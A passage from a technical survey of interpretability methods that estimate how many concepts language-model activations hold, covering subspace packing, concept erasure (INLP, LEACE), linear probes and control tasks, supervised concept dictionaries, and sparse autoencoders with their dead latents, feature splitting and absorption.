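A space of width d holds at most d/r mutually orthogonal subspaces of dimension r, which is 409 for r = 10 and d = 4,096. To fit more, we have to allow overlap, and two subspaces overlap more than two directions do. If we project a unit vector from one random subspace onto another, each of the r coordinates of the projection has a typical size of 1/√d, so the projection's root-mean-square length is √(r/d).

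Some vectors overlap by more than √(r/d). The largest cosine between any vector in the first subspace and any vector in the second is about 2√(r/d), a slight overestimate when r is small. At r = 10 and d = 4,096, √(r/d) is 0.049 and 2√(r/d) is 0.099, compared with 0.016 for two single directions.

The table below shows how many subspaces random placement can fit at a width of 4,096 if the largest cosine between each pair must stay below a tolerance ε (our arithmetic). Where orthogonal subspaces are the better choice, the table shows their number instead.

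| Dimension r | Subspaces at ε = 0.1 | Subspaces at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 15,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 409 | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The first row exceeds the earlier guarantees for single directions because we computed it from the exact distribution of the angle instead of Hoeffding's inequality. Extra dimensions greatly reduce the number of subspaces that fit when the tolerance is near 2√(r/d), but exponentially many still fit when the tolerance is well above that value.

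Engels and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee by dividing nearly orthogonal directions into groups of r. Overlaps between the members of two groups can add up, so the directions have to meet a tolerance about r times smaller, which divides the exponent in the count by about r². Random subspaces do far better than this construction, as the table shows. At r = 10 and ε = 0.2, the construction wouldn't beat 409 orthogonal subspaces. Engels and colleagues note that if their guarantee were close to the true limit, models would have a strong reason to use as few dimensions per feature as possible. The upper limit for single directions also applies to subspaces, since picking one direction from each subspace gives a nearly orthogonal set.

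Subspaces also lower the number of concepts that can be active together. Fel and colleagues point out that active subspaces can be linearly independent only if their dimensions add up to at most d. Otherwise, different combinations of positions within the subspaces can produce the same activation, even if we know which concepts are present.

Interference sets a tighter limit on how many concepts can be active at once. Suppose we count a concept as present when the activation's projection onto its subspace is longer than 0.5. With a million random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions and active concepts of length 1, keeping false alarms below one per input allows at most 37 active concepts if each subspace has r = 2 dimensions, and 21 if r = 10. The limit for single directions was 45, so going from one dimension to ten roughly halves the number of concepts that can be active (our arithmetic).

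### Measuring a concept's dimension with labels

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced a supervised method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept's label, removes the activations' component along the classifier's weight vector, and repeats with a new classifier on what remains until accuracy drops to chance. The number of rounds before that drop gives the number of directions from which a probe can predict the label.

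Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single edit can remove all linear information about a yes-or-no concept. Their method, LEACE, makes the average activation the same for inputs with the concept and inputs without it. A linear probe's average output on a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so when the two averages are equal, no linear probe can have a lower squared or logistic error than a constant guess.

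Let δ be the difference in means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is

x′ = x − (b·(x − μ)) δ, with b = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

The edit measures the concept along b and subtracts it along δ. Since b·δ = 1, the difference between the two means becomes δ − δ = 0. Every correction points along δ, so the matrix multiplying x − μ in the subtracted term has rank one.

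The cat-and-happy example shows how INLP can need several rounds when LEACE needs one edit. INLP first finds the readout direction for "cat", (1, −0.75), and removes it. The four texts then lie on a line, at 0 for neither concept, 0.6 for cat only, 1 for happy only and 1.6 for both. A cut-off at 0.3 still classifies three of the four texts correctly for "cat", so INLP removes this direction too, which erases "happy" along with "cat".

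LEACE reads along (1, −0.75) but subtracts along (1, 0), the representation vector of "cat". Every text then has a cat value of one half, and the readout for "happy" remains exact. INLP leaves part of the concept behind because it removes the direction along which a probe reads, which can differ from the direction along which the network writes. INLP's count of two directions and LEACE's single edit are both correct, but only LEACE's edit matches the one representation vector of "cat".

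INLP can also overcount a concept's dimensions when the sample is small. At a width of 4,096, a linear classifier can perfectly separate any 4,097 activations in general position, whatever their labels, so researchers have to measure accuracy on texts the classifier wasn't trained on.

LEACE needs only a rank-one edit to erase any yes-or-no label, so such an edit doesn't prove that the underlying feature is one-dimensional. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle and the label is "weekend". LEACE flattens the circle onto a line, with Saturday and Sunday at −0.43 and 0.43, Wednesday at 0, and the other days at least 0.78 from the centre. No linear probe can then achieve a lower logistic error than a constant guess, but a rule that accepts distances from the centre between 0.2 and 0.6 still identifies the weekend perfectly (our arithmetic).

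When each of the seven days has its own label, LEACE removes the space spanned by the differences between the days' average activations. This space has two dimensions if the averages lie exactly on a circle, and at most six otherwise. The number of dimensions removed is a better measure of the feature's dimension, although it still depends on which labels people chose.

The number of successful probes is a poor measure of dimension. Each day is a corner of the heptagon, so a straight line can separate it from the other six, and seven probes work perfectly in two dimensions. The same holds for any number of points on a circle, but the gap the line must pass through narrows as points are added. For evenly spaced points, it shrinks from 0.38 times the radius with 7 points to 0.13 with 12 and 0.00015 with 365 (our arithmetic).

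### How a sparse autoencoder covers a circle

Four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly. An SAE may still learn many more, because its sparsity penalty is lower when each point activates only one latent. On a circle of radius 1, the penalty averages 1.27λ with the four latents and would be λ with a separate latent for every point (our arithmetic).

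Dalili and Mahdavi show why this incentive exists in any number of dimensions r, when a feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too large. Suppose the dictionary already contains r orthogonal directions that span the subspace. The penalty shrinks each latent value by s, leaving an error of s along each direction. Along the diagonal between the directions, these errors combine to s√r. A new latent lowers the loss whenever the error along its vector exceeds s, so adding one along the diagonal helps even though the dictionary could already represent every point.

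They also prove a lower bound on the number of latents for SAEs that activate fewer than r latents per r-dimensional feature. With k active latents and a relative error of ε, the number must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^((r−k)/k). With one active latent, this minimum grows as 1/ε for a circle and as the ninth power of 1/ε for a ten-dimensional feature. Keeping the error on the circle to at most 10% requires 32 evenly spaced latents (our arithmetic).

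Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, finds no natural end to this process. At the ideal optimum, a wide enough dictionary has a separate latent for each ray of data, though points too close to the centre to be worth encoding get none. Infinitely many rays pass through a continuous circle, so the number of latents can keep growing with the dictionary.

Latents used to represent a circle are not available for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this trade-off in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where a feature manifold is a curved set of positions, such as a circle or a sphere, that a feature can take. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found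 grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because adding latents to common manifolds reduces the loss more than using them for rare features does. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

It is uncertain whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on spheres whose points all had the same length, some SAEs kept improving as latents were added, into the thousands. When the lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the improvement levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The second case is more realistic, since the circles in language models vary in radius.

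The encoder may explain the difference. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.95 activates within 18 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it activates within 62 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never activates (our arithmetic). One latent therefore can't cover the same narrow arc at every strength. Dorrell's ideal optimum has no such encoder, so it avoids this limitation.

SAEs for language models show signs of both behaviours. Latents that tile a manifold closely should have nearly parallel decoder vectors, but Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2. In one of these SAEs, the nearly identical neighbours never activated. But Dalili and Mahdavi counted 77 latents in a Mistral 7B SAE that responded selectively to month names, an average of more than six per month. Some of these may represent the contexts in which a month appears rather than its position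 on the circle.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

If penalising each latent separately causes the problem, an SAE can select whole groups of latents instead. Dalili and Mahdavi's version keeps the groups whose values have the greatest combined length and sets all others to zero. Every latent in a selected group can be active without an extra penalty. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole colour circle, which can then switch on as one unit.

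Fel and colleagues tested three such designs on known circles, spheres and other shapes. The designs recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance. An ordinary SAE recovered 53%, because it scattered each shape over several latents. On DINOv3, descriptions with groups of two to four directions also took fewer bits than those with single directions.

The results for language models are more mixed. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their version on GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six latents and compared it with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of decoder vectors (24,576). They selected units that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and used up to six latent values to predict which member of the family was present. The groups reached 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE. But they preserved the model's next-token predictions slightly less well, and their activity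 was harder to predict from short written descriptions.

In Mistral 7B, eight groups of latents responded selectively to month names, compared with 77 individual latents. The most important group contained all twelve months in calendar order. Grouping reduces the overcount, but it can merge concepts that people would count separately. One group in GPT-2 small responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its six dimensions.

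## How many concepts can supervised probes establish?

An accurate probe shows that a hyperplane, the flat boundary where w·x + c = 0, separates texts that people labelled as having a concept from the rest. This doesn't mean the network has a feature for the concept. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, and a probe supports only the lowest two: that the activation contains information about the concept, and that a certain kind of readout can recover it.

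Saying that the network uses the feature is a stronger claim. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that single neurons in the Pythia language models detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

### How many labellings can a hyperplane separate?

Suppose we have n activations in a space of width d and label each one "yes" or "no" at random. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. Cover proved in 1965 that a hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly

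S(n, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, i)

of them, where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. The activations must be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Otherwise the count can be lower.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n points stays separable for at least one label of the new point. It stays separable for both labels if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for S(n, d−1) labellings. Therefore

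S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d−1)

and the formula follows from S(1, d) = 2. In a plane, it gives 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the probability that n − 1 fair coin flips produce fewer than d heads. This probability is 1 when n is at most d, and one half when n = 2d. Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to 3,584 of its activations, and half of all labellings of 7,168. The constant c in a probe acts as one more dimension, which raises these numbers to 3,585 and 7,170. The fraction of labellings that can be separated drops sharply around 7,168 points. With 5% fewer points, fewer than 1 in 100,000 labellings cannot be separated, and with 5% more, only about 1 in 50,000 can be (our arithmetic).

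A perfect fit on a few thousand training examples therefore shows nothing about the network. The number of separable labellings doesn't measure how many concepts the network represents either. At this width, 100,000 texts have about 10⁶⁷⁰⁰ separable labellings (our arithmetic), and almost none of them correspond to a property anyone could name.

Accuracy on new texts is better evidence than accuracy on the training texts. If the labels are assigned by coin flip, a probe gets half of the new texts right on average, however well it fits the training texts. But when researchers train many probes, some can score well by chance. Among 16,000 probes for such random labels, each tested on 72 new texts, the best would get about 74% right (our arithmetic).

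### Control tasks

A probe can score well even on new texts without detecting the intended concept. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb without using any grammatical information in the activation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

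Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers. The real task has 45 possible tags, and they drew the random tags with the same frequencies. The results for the first layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

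The larger nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it memorises random tags far better. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it more selective. Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

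*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies the method to part-of-speech probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes it more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new texts, so selectivity is just the held-out accuracy minus chance. The original control is informative because words recur in new texts, so a probe can beat chance by memorizing their labels.

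Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction behind control tasks. They define the aim of probing as estimating how much information the activation R carries about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's average logarithmic loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower limit on the information the activation carries about the tag. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest limit. On this view, learning the task and finding it in the activation are the same thing, and there is no reason to prefer simple probes.

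They compare the activation with a control that contains only the word itself, instead of using random labels. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

Pimentel and colleagues also point out that an activation can't contain more information about a tag than the sentence it came from. If every sentence has different activations, they contain just as much information as the sentence. If containing information about a property were enough to represent it, such a network would represent every property of its input, and counting concepts would be pointless. We can count concepts only after restricting the readout, for example to linear functions, and the count then measures how many concepts can be read easily from the activations.

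Another objection is to the assumption that an activation can't encode random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe predicted random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would rank as the worst of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Each random tag is a fixed function of the word, so an activation that identifies the word also determines the tag. High accuracy on random tags can therefore come from the activation as well as from the probe.

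Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted the control to difference in means, a method researchers had used to find a direction for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They scored the direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, at the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5. Noël took the 204 prompt pairs from one such study and randomly swapped the labels within each pair, which removes the concept from the average difference. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models.

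The test set helps to explain this, because its test questions were multiple-choice and its ordinary requests weren't. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, so many directions related to prompt format would also do well. Noël's result shows that these scores are weak evidence that the models recognise tests, but it doesn't show that they can't.

### Separating groups instead of single points

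In Cover's count, each activation has its own label, but real concepts apply to whole groups of activations, such as all occurrences of a word. In their 2018 theory of manifold capacity, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky therefore give every group a random label and calculate how many groups per dimension a hyperplane can separate in half of all cases. When each group is a single point, the answer is Cover's threshold of 2.

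Groups that spread out are harder to separate. In the extreme case, each of P groups extends without limit in D directions of its own. The probe's weight vector must then be orthogonal to all P·D of these directions, because any group it isn't orthogonal to would cross the hyperplane. This leaves d − PD dimensions in which each group is a single point. By Cover's threshold, P = 2(d − PD), so

P/d = 2/(1 + 2D)

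Most groups lie between these extremes. For balls with random positions, we calculated the following values for a width of 3,584.

| Each group | Groups per dimension | Groups at width 3,584 |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | 2 | 7,168 |
| 10-dimensional ball, radius half the centre's distance from the origin | 0.36 | 1,300 |
| 10-dimensional ball of unlimited radius | 0.095 | 341 |

For groups with irregular shapes, the theory computes an effective radius and dimension. Mamou and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020. In BERT and similar models, they found that groups of words with the same part of speech became easier to separate from each other over the layers, especially when the words were ambiguous. The groups also became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated. In 2025, Kirsanov and colleagues used the theory to study prompting and reported that methods with similar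 accuracy changed the geometry of the activations in different ways.

Manifold capacity is more informative than the fit of a single probe because it measures how compactly a layer arranges a set of groups. But the researcher chooses the groups, and capacity measures how many of them could take arbitrary labels, not how many concepts the network has learned.

### Which families of concepts fit together?

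Both counts take the activations as given, but we can also ask whether any arrangement of activations would let linear probes separate a whole family of concepts. Suppose a table has a row for each concept and a column for each text, with a plus sign where the concept applies and a minus sign elsewhere. The table's sign rank is the smallest width at which we can choose a vector for each concept and each text so that every dot product has the sign shown in the table. Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that some tables with n rows and n columns have a sign rank proportional to n, so no fixed width is enough for every family.

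Weller and colleagues applied this to search engines in 2025. An embedding model gives each query and document a vector and returns the documents with the largest dot products, so the queries take the place of concepts. In their test, each query had two relevant documents out of 50,000, and the top 100 results from leading embedding models included fewer than a fifth of the relevant documents. By optimising the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, they estimated that a width of 4,096 could allow queries to retrieve every possible pair from about 250 million documents.

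Sign rank can't explain these limits, however, because four dimensions are enough for every pair among any number of documents. Give each document its own angle u and the vector (cos u, sin u, cos 2u, sin 2u). For the pair at angles s and t, the score

−(1 − cos(u − s))(1 − cos(u − t))

is zero for those two documents and negative for all others. Multiplying it out shows that it is a linear readout of the four coordinates plus a constant. The catch is that the gap between the right documents and the next best can shrink with the fourth power of the number of documents. With 1,000 evenly spaced documents and vectors of length 1, it can be less than a billionth (our arithmetic). As with the days of the week on a circle, what limits the number of concepts in practice is the margin, not whether a separating hyperplane exists.

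### Dictionaries of 16,000 named concepts

Researchers can now train about as many supervised directions as an SAE has latents. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained directions for about 16,000 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, so it has about seven supervised directions per dimension.

Wu and colleagues took their list of concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents with descriptions written by language models. They used its entries for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2. They note that such descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The number 16,000 comes from the size of an SAE and a cap on how many descriptions they collected, so it is not an independent estimate of how many concepts the models represent.

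For each concept, GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, wrote 72 responses that included it. Every concept shared the same 72 negative examples, which were ordinary responses from the Gemma model under study. The examples cost about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 for the whole list (our arithmetic). In tests on ten concepts, performance levelled off before 144 examples, so the cost could be lower.

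Wu and colleagues trained two dictionaries on these texts, one with difference in means and one with a new method, ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector w that serves as both the readout vector, for detection, and the representation vector, for steering. The detection score of a token with activation x is ReLU(w·x). During training, the method multiplies w by the average of the highest detection scores in the text, adds the result to every token's activation, and adjusts w to make the response with the concept more likely. A penalty pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero.

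The researchers also trained a model to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from its description, without examples. For concepts the model hadn't seen, the predicted vectors were only slightly worse at detection than vectors learned from examples. Any description produces a direction, so the number of supervised directions has no natural limit.

A two-dimensional map of the ReFT-r1 vectors for Gemma 2 2B shows clusters for text, code and mathematics, with related concepts close together within each cluster. One cluster contains several concepts about error messages that differ only in details, such as whether the error concerns files or servers. The map shows which vectors are neighbours but not the angles between them, so it doesn't measure their overlap. We know only that the vectors can't all be linearly independent, because there are 16,000 of them in 2,304 dimensions. At least 13,696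 of the scores w·x are therefore weighted sums of the others.

A much smaller supervised dictionary has stronger evidence behind it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The dictionary has one difference-in-means direction for each value of the sentence properties that earlier research had found the model uses. Rebuilding activations from these directions preserved the model's behaviour on the task, removing them destroyed it, and changing individual properties had the expected effect. These results support much stronger claims than a probe can, but building the dictionary required knowing the properties in advance.

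### Why correlated labels make probes overlap

Suppose the representation vectors of "cat" and "happy" are orthogonal and have length 1. Half of all texts are about cats, and half of all texts are happy, but 75% of the cat texts are happy compared with 25% of the others. As in the earlier example of an unbalanced sample, each difference in means includes half of the other concept's vector. The two directions have a cosine of 0.8, although the underlying vectors are orthogonal. In general, if both concepts are present in half of the texts and their labels have a correlation of ρ, the cosine is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

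Using equal numbers of texts with and without cats doesn't help, because happy texts would still make up 75% of one group and 25% of the other. Happy texts also have to be equally common in both groups. For 16,000 concepts, this would mean balancing about 128 million pairs of concepts.

Whitening corrects for the correlation without a new sample. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives the readout vector that LEACE uses. In the example, the resulting directions have a cosine of 0 if there is no noise. The cosine rises to 0.12 if the noise variance in each direction is a tenth of the variance of each feature's value, and to 0.53 if the two variances are equal (our arithmetic). Some overlap is useful when there is noise, because happy texts are more likely to be about cats, which makes the readout for "happy" evidence about cats.

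But whitening gives a readout vector, and converting it back into a representation vector can restore the overlap. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe a formula for this conversion, which they use on image models:

a = cov(x, z) / var(z)

Here z is the output of the readout. The formula assumes that everything else in the activation varies independently of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept with an exact readout, it is the same as difference in means, so in our example the cosine is again 0.8. Fitting all the feature vectors together by linear regression would avoid this, but every text would need a label for every correlated concept, and AxBench labels each text for only one concept.

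AxBench's sampling probably creates overlap of this kind. The positive examples for a concept all come from one genre, while the shared negative examples are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. If each genre adds its own vector to the activation, and all genre and concept vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the difference-in-means directions for two code concepts have a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.12 for two text concepts and −0.20 for a code and a text concept (our arithmetic). Some of the clustering by genre in the ReFT-r1 map might have a similar cause, although that method learns its vectors differently. The positive and negative examples also come from different models, and any difference in writing style adds a shared component to every direction. If that component were as long as a concept vector, the cosine for two text concepts would rise from 0.12 to 0.53.

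The choice of texts can also produce different directions for what should be the same concept. Noël combined six ways of telling a model that it was being tested with six ways of presenting an ordinary request, and computed a difference in means for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37. Adding more tasks couldn't correct this, because one task was enough to determine the direction for a given wording almost exactly.

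Two directions for the same concept can have a cosine of 0.37, while directions for two concepts whose representation vectors are orthogonal can have a cosine of 0.8. We therefore can't determine how many distinct features the network has by counting the nearly orthogonal directions in a supervised dictionary.

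## How many features do sparse autoencoders find?

Researchers have trained SAEs with tens of millions of latents, but they choose that number themselves. To learn anything about the network from it, we need to know how many latents ever become active, whether separate training runs produce the same latents, and how well the latents match the true features in artificial data.

### Dictionary sizes, dead latents and active latents

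Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. Their larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had larger shares of dead latents. We calculated the last column.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

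The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only 11 times as many live ones. The number of dead latents depends heavily on the training method, so the number of live ones doesn't show that the layer has about 12 million features. An inactive latent receives no training signal from the usual loss, so it can stay dead even if there are features it could represent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which describes OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, uses an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With this loss, almost no latents are dead at the end of training.

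Some latents counted as dead may just represent rare concepts. If a concept appears once in 10 million tokens on average, a latent that detects it perfectly still has a 37% chance of staying inactive throughout the sample (our arithmetic).

In all three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. This number corresponds to k, the number of active features, but doesn't measure it, because researchers control the number of active latents through the sparsity penalty or set it directly. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B that ranged from 80 to 320 active latents per token.

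### How much do SAEs leave unexplained?

In the range they tested, Templeton and colleagues found no point at which adding latents stopped improving a dictionary's reconstructions, as would happen if the dictionary contained every feature. Their training loss fell roughly as a power of the amount of compute, and the best number of latents for a given amount of compute also grew as a power of it. The size of their dictionaries therefore reflects how much compute they had available.

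They also found that a dictionary must be larger to have a latent for a rarer concept. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i, a dictionary must include twice as many concepts to cover those half as common. Returns from enlarging the dictionary would then diminish steadily, with no size at which they suddenly stop.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a formula for this decline. Its SAEs were for embeddings of scientific abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text, so the numbers may differ for a residual stream. With n latents, 16 of them active, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.61/n^0.12 for astronomy and 0.67/n^0.13 for computer science. Halving the error takes 200 to 300 times as many latents. Reducing it to 1% only by adding latents would take more than 100 trillion of them (our arithmetic).

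The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Other SAEs score much higher, but Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that high scores can be misleading. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction.

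Let w be the share of variance along that direction. If u_1 is the unexplained share along it and u_rest the unexplained share everywhere else, then

u_total = w u_1 + (1 − w) u_rest

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so u_1 is close to zero and the total unexplained fraction is about (1 − w) u_rest. In GPT-2, w is 0.97 and the SAE leaves 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total is 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4%, so the SAE appears to explain 99.6% of the variance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the reported explained variance was 99.96%, although the SAE left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

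These SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension and 64 active on each token. Larger public SAEs have the same problem to a lesser extent. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for a later generation of Gemma models, excluding the dominant direction makes the unexplained share about 2.1 times as high.

Engels and colleagues showed in 2025 that a linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error, so the unexplained variance isn't just random noise. Both missing features and latent values shrunk by the sparsity penalty would produce such error, so we can't convert the unexplained variance into a number of missing features.

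### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even the live latents don't have to correspond one-to-one with features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. In a larger SAE for the same model, separate latents responded to digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64 text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Dorrell argues that the training objective splits base64 into three specific latents even if the network also represents base64 in general. Suppose the network adds one vector for base64 and another for which of the three kinds it is, all orthogonal and of length 1. A dictionary that copies this structure needs four latents. Two are active on each token, each with a value of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with one latent for each sum, such as "base64 plus digits", needs only three. One is active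 on each token, with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.4λ. This second dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well with a lower penalty, but it has no latent for base64 in general.

Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is active. To test whether a dictionary with the latents "dog" and "golden retriever" can be optimal, Dorrell takes the values of "golden retriever" on all texts where "dog" is inactive, subtracts the overall mean of "golden retriever", and rescales the results so that the latent's lowest possible value becomes −1. In an optimal dictionary, the negative of the cosine between the two decoder vectors must lie within the range of these numbers. If "golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is, all the numbers are −1, so the cosine must be 1. The two latents would then have the same decoder vector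 and couldn't represent different concepts.

Chanin and colleagues (2025) described a related problem called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another that combines "dog" with "golden retriever". On a text about golden retrievers, the combined latent can reconstruct the activation by itself, so the sparsity penalty keeps the dog latent inactive. Someone who used the dog latent to find texts about dogs would miss every text about golden retrievers, even though the network represents golden retrievers as dogs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is missing.

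Dictionaries that are too small have a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. A latent for one feature can include part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. In the earlier example, 75% of the cat texts are happy, compared with 25% of the others. If an SAE has a latent for "cat" but none for "happy", and the "cat" latent reconstructs only a_cat, the missing feature causes an average squared error of 0.25. With the decoder vector a_cat + 0.5 a_happy and a suitable constant, the error falls to 0.19, because knowing that a text is about a cat helps predict whether it is happy (our arithmetic, ignoring the sparsity penalty). Difference in means gave the same vector for these texts.

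The number of live latents can be higher than the number of features they represent, as when several latents each cover part of one circular feature, or lower, as when one latent mixes several features. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, address splitting and absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary. For example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512, and so on. General concepts are the most useful to a small dictionary, so they tend to keep their own latents early in the dictionary.

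In 2025, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and concluded that SAEs "do not find canonical units of analysis". This fits Dorrell's finding that categories keep getting finer as a dictionary grows. The limiting case describes a tendency, since researchers will not reach the size it requires, which is about N²/2 latents for N recorded activations, or 500 billion for a sample of a million. The latents also depend on the text. Real SAEs satisfy Dorrell's conditions on their training data, but increasingly violate them on data that differ from it.

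### Do different training runs find the same latents?

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained several SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another.

Runs may overlap only partly because the network has many more features than the dictionary has room for, and each run finds a different selection. If so, the overlap can be used to estimate the total number of features, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals in one catch reappear in the next. An overlap of 30% would imply about 3.3 times as many features as latents (our arithmetic). But this calculation assumes that every latent matches a real feature and that each run is equally likely to find any feature.

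Tests on artificial data give reason to doubt that every latent matches a real feature. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from known directions, with about 60 active at a time. With 3,072 directions, the latents of a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true directions they were matched to. With 12,288 directions, the average was 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.14 that random vectors would reach (our arithmetic). Across all settings and methods, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Runs disagreed mostly because their latents were wrong, not because each had found different true directions.

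Choi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the one-pass encoder. Their method solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, much like basis pursuit, then recalculates the active values without the sparsity penalty. It also discourages similar directions among latents that are active together. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real language and vision models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for latent values, compared with the average of six SAE designs.

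But agreement between runs can't rule out every error. If splitting and absorption lower the training loss, a better optimiser should produce them in every run. Choi and colleagues used artificial data that had no general and specific features, so they couldn't test whether the new method avoids splitting and absorption.

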